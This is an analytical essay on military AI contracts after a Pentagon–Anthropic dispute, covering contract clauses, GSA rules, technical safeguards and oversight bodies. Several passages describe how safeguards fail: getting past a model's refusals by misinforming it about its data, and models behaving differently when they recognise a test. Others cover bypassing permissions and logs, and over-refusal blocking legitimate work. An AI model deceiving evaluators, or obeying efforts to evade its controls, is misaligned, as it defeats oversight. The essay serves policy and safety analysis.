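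The mention of purchased data is a gain for OpenAI, because current law leaves such data largely unprotected and it was Amodei's main example. The blogger thezvi, relying partly on private sources, says in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the Pentagon had insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of such data in its last talks with Anthropic. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI within days roughly what it had refused Anthropic. Bullock welcomed the new wording but could not see why the Pentagon would accept it after punishing Anthropic for a very similar request.

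In the earlier example, a Pentagon intelligence agency buys six months of location records for a city's 500,000 phones to find foreign spies. Under this agreement, it could not use OpenAI's models at all. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement, but the company did not publish the contract wording on this point. The exclusion applies to those agencies, not to all intelligence work. The February extract has rules for "intelligence activities", which suggests that other parts of the military, such as a regional command's intelligence staff, may use the models for them.

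If a regional command ran the project instead, its lawyers might say it was looking for foreign spies and was not *intentionally* watching the Americans whose profiles it produced along the way. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warns that this word "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products. She also thinks the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", leaves the Pentagon to interpret the ban.

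In a post that thezvi reprinted, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagined how a hostile Pentagon lawyer would read the new text. The lawyer would argue that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, roughly the interception of communications, so studying purchased records is not surveillance. The lawyer would also argue that a single search is not "tracking", because tracking implies persistence. Carson still considered the text an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith.

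His first argument is hard to reconcile with the text, since the parties would have had no reason to mention purchased data if using it could never break the ban. His second argument might excuse one search for phones near a building, but it would hardly excuse a file on half a million people's movements over six months. The word "intentionally" probably leaves a bigger gap, which the parties could close by banning such profiles whatever the project's purpose.

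OpenAI's staff defended the agreement. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works there part-time, wrote that the company was "not looking for loopholes", according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*, though he accepted that much depended on the details. Mulligan argued that critics cannot both distrust the government's reading of OpenAI's contract and believe that Anthropic's restrictions would have held. She is right that no wording will stop a customer acting in bad faith. But two sides acting in good faith can also read a clause differently, and an explicit ban gives them less to disagree about. Anthropic worried about this when the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable a system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those words would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate.

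### Termination and the type of contract

OpenAI says that it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke it. This remedy is slow, because the company must first find out about the breach, and by then the surveillance or the strike has already happened. Termination would also take the model away from every user, including the supply clerks. In wartime, the company may not be able to terminate at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

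A supplier's other remedies depend on the type of contract. Standard contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. When an agency buys a commercial product, it normally starts from the seller's usual terms, including any usage policy. The government can order changes or end the contract for its own convenience. If the two sides disagree, the supplier must usually keep working and claim compensation later under the Contract Disputes Act.

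The agreements of July 2025 were "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement for research, prototypes and some production. The purchasing rulebook and the Contract Disputes Act do not apply to them, so the parties can write their own rules on use, disputes and termination, which makes these agreements well suited to unusual safeguards. But a supplier that does not negotiate a remedy may not have one, because few standard terms apply by default. OpenAI has not said which type of agreement it signed in February. If a developer supplies the Pentagon through an integrator, it may also have to rely on its separate contract with the integrator.

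### Google, the May agreements and civilian agencies

The terms of Google's agreement with the Pentagon became public mainly through a report by The Information, a technology news outlet. A source confirmed to Axios that the agreement allows "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). According to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, Google reportedly has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

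OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own safeguards. If a Google filter blocks a lawful task, the Pentagon can ask for a change and Google must help. If an OpenAI filter blocks one, the published text doesn't make clear whether the filter or the "all lawful purposes" clause prevails. Google's terms therefore give a commander more certainty, while OpenAI's leave the company more control. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, called his employer's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google can still choose which projects to join. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarm technology after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported.

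Even less is public about the May agreements with eight companies. The Pentagon's announcement used the phrase "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. Without the full texts, outsiders cannot tell whether any of these companies kept limits as specific as OpenAI's on purchased data.

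| Agreement | What a party has published | What is only reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February and March | Extracts on weapons and surveillance; its own account of termination and the exclusion of intelligence agencies | The Pentagon's refusal of a similar data limit to Anthropic |
| Google, April | A statement that AI "should not" serve mass domestic surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | "All lawful use", no veto, and a duty to help adjust filters |
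| Eight companies, May | "Lawful operational use"; Oracle's "lawful use" | Terms similar to Google's for several of them |
| Civilian purchases through GSA | Two drafts and a final clause | Nothing of importance |

Civilian agencies have moved away from the Pentagon's approach. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have let agencies use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But it would not have required suppliers to retrain their models, so it would have applied mainly to usage policies and filters, and many trained refusals could have remained in place.

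After suppliers objected, GSA published a new draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, by the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), found that both terms were gone and that the government could now use a model only for the work described in the contract. But Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) listed a "no refusals" requirement among the remaining duties. Pullin and colleagues compared the two drafts term by term, so their reading is probably right.

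GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* mentions neither of the disputed terms. The clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time and requires suppliers to report within seven days any change that materially weakens safeguards. It also overrides a supplier's conflicting commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause governs purchases through GSA, so it does not change the Pentagon's classified agreements, but parts of it could be useful in them.

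### Terms the two sides could use

A contract could list permitted uses, such as translation, supply planning, intelligence summaries and missile defence. The developer would know what to test, and the military would know which uses it could rely on when planning. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for "minimal refusal rates", citing records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The parties could turn that request into a maximum refusal rate for each listed use, which the developer would have to meet or pay a penalty. Since the military cannot foresee everything it will need, a list works better as a set of guaranteed uses than as a complete set of allowed ones.

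For sensitive uses outside the list, the contract could require the military to consult the developer without giving it a veto. The developer could warn, for example, that the current version often mistakes buses for trucks, and the commander would then decide. To avoid the kind of phone call Emil Michael complained about, the commander could go ahead if no answer came within an hour. The military would give up some secrecy and a little time. The developer would need staff with security clearances on call day and night, and the Pentagon might still ignore its advice.

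Michael also feared that a supplier would withdraw its model in the middle of an operation. The developer could promise never to do this and to give notice before it stopped supplying the military. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, so six to nine months' notice seems realistic. The developer would give up its quickest remedy, so it should get a narrower one in return, under which the Pentagon would stop the disputed use while all other work continued. The notice period should also apply to the Pentagon, so that it could not drop a supplier overnight as it tried to drop Anthropic. In a related protection, GSA's June draft required the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

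Version pinning, the right to keep a fixed version of a model, addresses the D.C. Circuit's fear that the next Claude might refuse work the current one does. The Pentagon could test a new version and stay with the old one if the new one did worse. GSA's March draft asked suppliers to make reasonable efforts to offer both versions side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Under the final clause, a supplier must give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If the model's maker retires it, the supplier must report this within five business days and use its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

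A month is a short time to test a model that helps choose targets, so a military contract would need to allow longer. This need not conflict with Hegseth's wish for new models within 30 days of release, because commanders would have the right, but not the obligation, to pin a version (keep using it after a newer one comes out). The developer would have to support old versions, perhaps for years, and a unit that kept one would miss the fixes made in later ones.

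A contract could lift Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons one weapon at a time, when a model passed an agreed test. It would name the model version, the weapon, the type of place where it would be used and the highest acceptable error rate. A programme manager planning a weapon for 2030 would have a target. The developer would see evidence from realistic trials, but could not keep refusing after a pass. The two sides would probably argue over the error rate, and a pass would be less reassuring because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. This would not help with the surveillance ban, which is a matter of principle.

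Someone must also decide whether a particular use falls within a limit. Under a standard contract, the Pentagon acts on its own reading, and a dispute may take months or years to resolve. Under an "other transaction", both sides could instead choose an independent arbiter who is cleared to see the classified facts. The developer would no longer need to inspect operations itself, but it would have to accept rulings it disliked. The Pentagon would object, with some reason, that an arbiter who can halt a lawful operation is another private veto. That objection is weaker if the arbiter rules in advance only on programmes that will run for years, and reviews urgent uses afterwards. OpenAI has said the Pentagon plans a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials, but describes it as a forum for dialogue.

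### An invented case: six hours to find 400 people

Suppose an American brigade is evacuating US citizens from a foreign port as enemy forces approach. The last ship leaves in six hours, and the embassy cannot find about 400 people. An officer suggests using a model to compare the phones now in the city with purchased location records from the United States, since a phone that spent most of the past year in Ohio probably belongs to an American. The model would search the movements of millions of people, a use nobody considered when the contract was signed.

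Under an **"any lawful use"** contract, the brigade's lawyer might approve the search within an hour, since the law places few limits on purchased data and the purpose is to save lives. That leaves five hours for the search and the rescue, provided the model does not refuse. The contract requires nothing afterwards. The Pentagon's own rules on Americans' data still apply, but the developer never learns of the search, and the brigade now has a tested method for finding almost anyone, which someone might next use to look for protesters.

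**A fixed prohibition.** If the contract bans bulk searches of Americans' location data, the officer may not use the model for one, even in a real emergency. She could ask for an amendment, but Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts for three months without agreeing on one. She could turn to another supplier's model, if her network has one and its terms allow the search. Otherwise her staff must call relatives and check hotels, and they will probably find fewer people. On a closed network, nothing but the contract would stop her from using the model anyway, and the developer might never know. Because the ban has no emergency exception, nobody can get round it by inventing an emergency.

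**Emergency use with later review.** The brigade commander signs a one-page statement that lives are at risk and no other method will work in time. The statement also names the data and the hour when access ends. He needs no permission from the developer, so this step adds perhaps 20 minutes to the lawyer's check. The software logs every search. Staff tell the developer within a day and delete the records within three days, and the arbiter reviews the log within a month. If the emergency was genuine, the two sides can discuss adding similar rescues to the list of permitted uses. If it was not, the command loses its right to use the emergency clause for a year and the Pentagon must inform Congress.

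Later review works fairly well here because the main danger is that someone keeps or reuses the records, which deletion and a log make less likely. It would work badly if the brigade had wanted the model to choose and attack people by itself, because the arbiter cannot undo a strike. The contract should exclude such attacks from the emergency clause and put urgent defensive uses, such as shooting down missiles, on the permitted list beforehand. It should also limit repeated use of the clause, since almost any wartime task can look urgent. For example, after a second emergency of the same kind, the Pentagon could have 60 days to negotiate a permanent term or stop that use.

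## What can technical controls enforce?

A contract can forbid an officer to search Americans' location records, but it cannot prevent the search. OpenAI says it also protects its red lines by keeping its models in data centres, behind a safety stack that it runs itself (trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring), and by having its own cleared staff work with the military. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's employees, Amodei called such measures "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He later apologised for the memo (Fortune, 2026), but it contains a serious technical argument.

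### Keeping the model in a data centre

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because this "would require edge deployment", meaning a copy of the model on the weapon. A drone that relies on a distant computer loses its guidance when the enemy jams its radio link, and an interceptor closing on a missile may not have time to wait for an answer. If the weights never leave the data centre, nobody can install the model on weapons like these.

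Other weapons can be fully autonomous without carrying a large model. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can finish an attack by itself after a person selects the target. Suppose a language model selected the target instead. The drone sends pictures of a road to a data centre, where the model picks out a truck. Ordinary software sends back the truck's position, and a small program on the drone steers it into the truck. Because no person chose the truck, the whole system is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, even though the language model runs only in the data centre. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter for a drone that can circle for an hour.

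During its talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic rejected a proposal for cloud-only deployment as a compromise on weapons, according to an anonymous source in The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*. Anthropic reportedly reasoned that networks now link drones to data centres, and that the military will want to keep those links as strong as it can. The engineering supports this reasoning even if the source's account is wrong. Transformer notes that drones of the kind flown in Ukraine often already use a cheap on-board computer for split-second recognition and the cloud for everything else.

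Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out weapons that must work without a link to the cloud, but not autonomous weapons in general. OpenAI also relies on its contract, existing law, its safety stack and its staff to prevent them.

A developer also gains little control from running its model in a data centre that someone else controls. Claude ran in cloud providers' data centres too, but Anthropic could not operate classifiers there, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). OpenAI says it will run and update its own classifiers, which would give it much more control. But in early March its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", and The Decoder reported that the two sides had three months to settle the technical details.

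The main drawback for the military is that a unit without a connection has no model. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) looked at what armed forces could build with Microsoft's cloud, including OpenAI's models. It found summarising and text generation directly useful, but recorded "severe concern" about access and operational security. A patrol whose link is jammed would lose its translation tool, even though no developer prohibits translation. A developer could avoid this by allowing a small translation model on devices not connected to any weapon.

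### What a request reveals

On a classified network, the developer may not see any requests. Even a reviewer who could read all of them often could not tell what they were for. Suppose a user sends twelve photographs of vehicles and asks which one is most likely to be carrying rockets. The user may be an analyst writing a report, an officer deciding whether to attack, or a program that forwards the answer to a drone. The request is the same in all three cases, but only the last involves a fully autonomous weapon.

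Amodei argued in his memo that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human is in the loop, whether the data concerns Americans, or whether a customer consented to supplying it. He added that getting past a model's refusals can be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

He somewhat overstates the difficulty with surveillance. If a file contains phone numbers and street addresses in Ohio, a classifier can detect that it probably concerns Americans, unless someone has replaced the addresses with codes. Nothing comparable exists for weapons, because any human review of the model's answer happens after the model has given it. The Verge quoted a source who made the same objection to OpenAI's classifiers, and Transformer repeated the account.

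### A thousand false alarms

Classifiers face a second difficulty even when a prohibited request is recognisable. Almost all requests are legitimate, so a very small error rate still produces a great many false alarms. Suppose a military network handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are prohibited. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. (These figures are invented.)

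| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Legitimate | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 flags are correct, or fewer than 1 in 100. If a stricter threshold cut false alarms to 100 a day but caught only 6 of the 10 prohibited requests, still only about 1 flag in 18 would be correct.

If the classifier blocks whatever it flags, it stops nine prohibited requests and a thousand legitimate ones. That is only one legitimate request in a thousand, but the errors would probably cluster in work that involves violence. If they all fell among 20,000 requests about targets and threats, the classifier would block 5 per cent of those requests. A targeting cell could hardly rely on such a tool, even though a supply clerk would never notice the errors.

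If the classifier only flags requests for review, it blocks no answers, but someone has to read the flags. At five minutes each, 1,009 flags would take 84 hours, or a full day's work for about eleven people. Reviewers would read the flags after the model had answered, which is too late to prevent a strike but could still be early enough to end a surveillance project in its first week.

Mass surveillance is also easier to find because it takes so many requests. Profiling the owners of 500,000 phones might require one request for each phone. A classifier that recognised only 1 per cent of those requests would still produce 5,000 flags from the same project. An ordinary user who sends 100 requests a day would set off a false alarm about once every ten days. A reviewer who sorted the flags by account would see the difference. This method fails if the project disguises its data, since a disguise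 that hides one request from the classifier will probably hide the rest.

Blocking makes most sense for a short list of things that are recognisable from the text and that no military user needs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Review after the fact works better for surveillance. Neither is much use for autonomous weapons, where the control has to sit between the model and the weapon.

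### Permissions

A permission limits what an account can reach, no matter what the user types. Commercial AI services already offer such controls. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they are in use, Google's service lets a customer assign roles such as administrator, user and viewer, and set permissions for individual resources. OpenAI has separate roles for an organisation and for each project within it, and only the organisation's owner can change some security settings.

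On a military network, a supply clerk's account might have access to the translation tool but not the targeting software. Perhaps forty accounts could search purchased location data, and only for investigations a lawyer had approved. The system can't determine anyone's intentions, but users must state a purpose before they get access, and someone has to sign for it.

Permissions can also make a classifier more useful. If all ten prohibited requests came from accounts with sensitive permissions, and those accounts sent 20,000 requests a day, reviewers could ignore the other 980,000. With false alarms still at 0.1 per cent, they would get 9 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, so nearly one in three flags would be right. There would be no improvement if sensitive work caused all the original false alarms.

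A model that can act as well as answer needs its own permissions. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) starts from a test question about handling a classified document. It lists the permissions an AI system would need to carry out each wrong answer, then removes them without blocking the right answer. In the worked example, removing two permissions stops the system from stamping "Top Secret" on unmarked lines and from passing secrets to someone without clearance.

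The same method works for weapons. To attack a truck that no human has chosen, a model needs permission to send the truck's position to a weapon. Without that permission, it can still rank trucks, but an officer must log in to a separate system and send the order. This restriction would enforce Anthropic's red line on weapons far more directly than keeping the model in a data centre. In May, one of the Pentagon's suppliers said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations (Altoona Mirror, 2026), and the restriction would help put that requirement into practice too.

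Permissions fail when the people who administer them want to bypass them. An administrator can grant a new role in seconds, and a programmer can write a script that copies the model's answer into the weapons system and presses "approve". Permissions can also block people who need access, for example when the only officer with the right role is asleep or dead. A temporary emergency role that expires after a few hours would deal with most such cases.

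### Company engineers on site

OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government use its models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A person on site can learn things that no classifier could detect. For example, an engineer helping a team connect its software will probably notice if it is being connected to a drone.

The Pentagon decides which programmes a developer's employee with a security clearance may enter. Her clearance also forbids her to discuss secret work with uncleared colleagues, so she might discover a breach and have no lawful way to tell the company's lawyers unless the company and the Pentagon had agreed on a cleared contact in advance. She also could not stop an operation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of the technology.

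She also works for a company that wants to keep its customer. Contracts obtained by The Intercept (2026) describe a close partnership in which the companies were to forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted that they could do this well. A developer's engineers are better placed to fix problems that both sides want fixed. If a filter keeps blocking intercepts about an ambush, someone who understands the model and can see the intercepts may find the cause in an afternoon.

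### Logs that show tampering

A log can make a breach hard to hide, though it cannot prevent one. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code, or fingerprint, calculated from the entry before it. If someone later alters or deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. That person could recalculate them all, so somebody outside the network must regularly receive a copy of the latest one. The fingerprint does not disclose the entries' contents, so even a developer without clearance could hold it.

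Ordinary logs are weaker than this. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper on civilian cyber operations, says that current logging systems lack the cryptographic guarantees needed to show that nobody has corrupted them. It also says that a model running on someone's own machine may leave no platform log at all. This is another argument for cloud-only deployment, perhaps a better one than OpenAI's argument about weapons.

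For decision support, the most useful log entries might be timestamps. A log can show that an officer approved forty targets in ten minutes, but not whether he had already studied them for an hour. It cannot record a conversation in the corridor or a file that someone carried to another network. It is also a complete list of what the military was looking for, which would be valuable to a spy, so the Pentagon has good reason not to share the entries.

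### Models trained for government

Training is the only technical control a developer keeps when its model is deployed on a closed network, and Anthropic used training partly to make Claude Gov less restrictive.

Training can enforce a limit on content, such as Claude's refusal to help make biological weapons, fairly well, because the forbidden material looks much the same whoever asks for it. It cannot reliably enforce either of Anthropic's red lines, because both depend on facts outside the request. A developer that tried would have to train the model to refuse anything that resembled targeting or bulk data analysis, which would block a lot of work it had agreed to support.

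The Pentagon worries that a supplier could embed restrictions in a model "that the government isn't aware of", as its side argued in court (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Testing reduces this risk but takes time. The Pentagon spent months on security tests before it approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

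The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" shows how little outsiders can learn about such training. OpenAI told Biddle that it had rejected those words and that they appeared only in a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted that hours later. OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off", but a model with ordinary safety training could still refuse very little.

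### Models as replaceable parts

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design for a military that fears its supplier more than it fears misuse. It defines "decision sovereignty" as state control over which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval. Companies may supply the models, but the state owns the rest of the system.

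Suppose a headquarters wants to find rocket launchers in drone footage. In Wei and Shu's design, the first layer of software records where each image came from and how reliable it is. Models from two companies then each list possible launchers in the same format. The state's own software compares the lists, sends disagreements to an analyst and switches to another model if one refuses. Further rules, also written by the state, check whether the result is fit to use. An officer then approves or rejects it, and a log records the model's version, the prompt, the rules that applied and what the humans did.

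This would deal well with several of Emil Michael's complaints. If a supplier withdrew its model, another would replace it, and a new version could not enter service until the state chose it. Wei and Shu suggest testing any system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

There is little evidence that the design would work. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and report no experiment. They base the design on the Energetic Paradigm, whose inner workings they withhold as trade secrets, and one of them lists an institute of that name as his affiliation. Some parts of the design have better support. For example, they cite joint guidance from the German and French cybersecurity agencies that recommends traceability, separate compartments and continuous supervision for systems built on language models.

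The replacement of Claude is a more realistic test of how easily a military can change models. Even with a shared output format, the rival models could still have answered the same prompts differently. Changing models also doesn't help if every available model refuses the same request.

Developers would like the rule in Wei and Shu's design that a model's output must never directly trigger an attack. The rule is stricter than Directive 3000.09 and close to what Anthropic wanted. The design protects a government from its supplier, but it doesn't protect the supplier, because the state would own the layer that enforces the rule and could remove it without telling anyone.

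### Who should hold each control

Neither side will trust a control that the other can secretly change. The best arrangement is usually for one side to operate the control and the other to have a way to check it.

| Control | Who should operate it | What the other side should get |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | The Pentagon or its cloud provider | The developer's consent is needed before anyone copies the model elsewhere |
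| Classifier | The developer writes it and the Pentagon runs it | The Pentagon tests each update; the developer receives error rates and daily totals, but no requests |
| Permissions | The Pentagon | The developer learns of any new link between its model and a weapon |
| Log | The Pentagon keeps the entries | Someone outside the Pentagon keeps the fingerprints |
| Trained refusals | The developer | The Pentagon receives a full list and tests the model before accepting it |
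| Final approval | A military officer | The log records who approved and when |

Control of the classifier is the hardest to divide. Palantir offered Anthropic and OpenAI one that would supposedly block certain uses, and Amodei dismissed it as a way to placate unhappy employees. Whether or not that was fair, a developer has little reason to trust a filter it cannot examine. The Pentagon cannot let a company change a filter overnight during a war. If the developer writes the updates and the Pentagon decides when to install them, neither can alter the classifier alone. Except for the few tasks on the agreed list, a commander should also be able to override a block immediately, provided the log records the override.

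A government that owns the computers could still remove any of these controls. To do so unnoticed, it would have to bypass the permissions, keep the company's engineers away and keep sending fingerprints from a log that no longer recorded everything. That would take the cooperation of quite a few people, any of whom might object. Stopping the fingerprints would be much simpler, but the intended recipients would know the same day.

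## Who could oversee military use besides the developer?

A log of approved strikes is useful only if someone outside the chain of command reads it and can act on it. The Pentagon's supporters and many of its critics agree that a public body, not a company, should do this. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for such a body, although it is about AI laboratories, not armies. It argues that an organisation controls a system only if a specific person can notice that it is going wrong, object, halt it and undo the result. Nobody can reverse a strike, so a military overseer needs the power to stop a dangerous use beforehand. Several American bodies can detect problems, but few can stop anything quickly.

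| Body | What it can see | What it can stop | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's defence committees | Waiver notices, annual reports, classified briefings | Any programme, if Congress passes a law or withholds money | Months to years |
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all the department's records | Nothing directly; it makes recommendations | Months |
| Pentagon testing office | Test plans and results | Full production of a major weapon, until it has reported | Months |
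| Weapons lawyers | A new weapon's design and intended use | A weapon they find unlawful | Before development and again before fielding |
| Intelligence overseers | Secret collection programmes | Little, unless Congress cuts the money | Months to years |
| Federal courts | Whatever the parties put in evidence | Any unlawful act, if someone has the right to sue | Weeks for an emergency order, years for a final one |

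### Congress

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes three duties Congress has placed on the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If it waives the directive, it has 30 days to send an unclassified notice with its reasons and the expected length of the waiver. The committees should therefore know whether Hegseth updated the directive this autumn, even if the public doesn't. But under a waiver, the military could have used a weapon for the first month of the Iran war before the committees heard of it.

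Congress gets much less information about general AI models. Its defence law for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April, but gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that it existed. The law also requires a standard method for assessing models by June 2027, and assessments of the major AI systems in use by January 2028. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, so the Pentagon may have replaced its current models several times by then. The law counts a system as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, which could leave out a targeting tool that forty specialists use.

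When officials ignore such duties, legislators often restrict their travel budgets. *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the Senate committee's draft defence bill, has two sections that limit travel money for Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate version contains many such restrictions, which last until officials meet set objectives. They inconvenience the official but don't stop a programme.

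The Pentagon can also act while Congress is still deciding. On 3 December it published a memo setting milestones for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to open by October 2027. Yet Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the defence bill as weak.

### Inspectors, testers and lawyers

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand almost any document in the department, including secret ones, and is the body best placed to find out how officers actually use a model. But the office is slow. In 2025 it took about eight months to investigate Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss air strikes. It published findings critical of him, so it can still examine a sitting secretary. But President Trump had dismissed the previous inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more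 than a dozen of his counterparts at other agencies. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, so a successor who opened an inquiry into AI targeting would know how easily a president can remove him.

The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth cut it to 46 people in May 2025, about half its former size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate's draft bill would have the office ensure that every autonomous weapon and AI system it covers works "against adaptive adversaries". An office that small could test a few weapons thoroughly but could hardly keep up with AI models that change monthly, so passing the bill without restoring the money would mostly produce paperwork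 rather than thorough testing.

Military lawyers review each new weapon before the Pentagon develops it and again before fielding. This is one of the few checks that work in advance, because a finding that a weapon is inherently unlawful should end the project. But the reviews cover weapons, so a model that ranks targets can avoid them if the Pentagon treats it as ordinary software. The lawyers also answer to the leaders whose plans they judge. In February 2025 Hegseth replaced the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The replacements give other lawyers a reason to hesitate before objecting, though they don't prove that any later review was wrong.

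### The Barrier Removal Board

In a January Department of War memo, Hegseth directed Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can weaken oversight because it can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or report them to Congress.

There is a reasonable case for such a board. Large departments accumulate rules whose purpose nobody remembers, and a unit may wait a year for one office to accept a security check that another has already done. A board that met monthly and had the power to settle such cases could save a lot of time without making anyone less safe.

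Most of the Pentagon's rules on AI are not statutes, and the memo's wording would let the board waive a test that the department's own policy requires for a language model. The board could not waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons, but software bought as a service will rarely fall under that law. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress if the board waived Directive 3000.09, but most of the department's other testing rules carry no such requirement.

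Michael also has several conflicting jobs. He negotiates with AI companies, his office set up the board, and he helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. An official whose main task is to field AI quickly should not also decide which checks to skip. Congress can solve part of this problem by writing the most important checks into law, so that the board cannot waive them.

### Intelligence overseers and judges

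The House and Senate intelligence committees can examine secret surveillance programmes and cut their funding. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises on them. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without the quorum it needs for most official work. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves foreign intelligence wiretaps, has no routine role when an agency buys the phone records of a city's residents.

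Ordinary courts can act quickly when a plaintiff knows exactly what the government did to it and can show its losses, as Anthropic could. Judge Lin suspended the measures against the company 17 days after it sued. But somebody whose movements appear in a secret profile usually doesn't know about it. Even a person who found out and won in court might protect only herself, unless she sued on behalf of a larger group, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court limited the power of district judges to issue orders that protect people who are not part of the case.

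Judges rarely review targeting decisions. After American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued, and in 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that the decision to strike was a political question outside the courts' authority. If families in Minab sued, a court would probably dismiss their case for the same reason.

### What Congress may put into law

Several bills would give these bodies firmer rules to apply. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 17 March. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to monitor or profile people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", or to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The surveillance ban would apply "regardless of the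 origin of the data", which would cover purchased records. Under the bill, an agency could not profile 500,000 phone owners to find a few spies among them.

The bill would also require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow Directive 3000.09 as it stood on 25 January 2023. Even if a later defence secretary rewrote the directive, the Pentagon would still have to follow the old text. OpenAI says its contract achieves something similar, but a statute would be far more secure.

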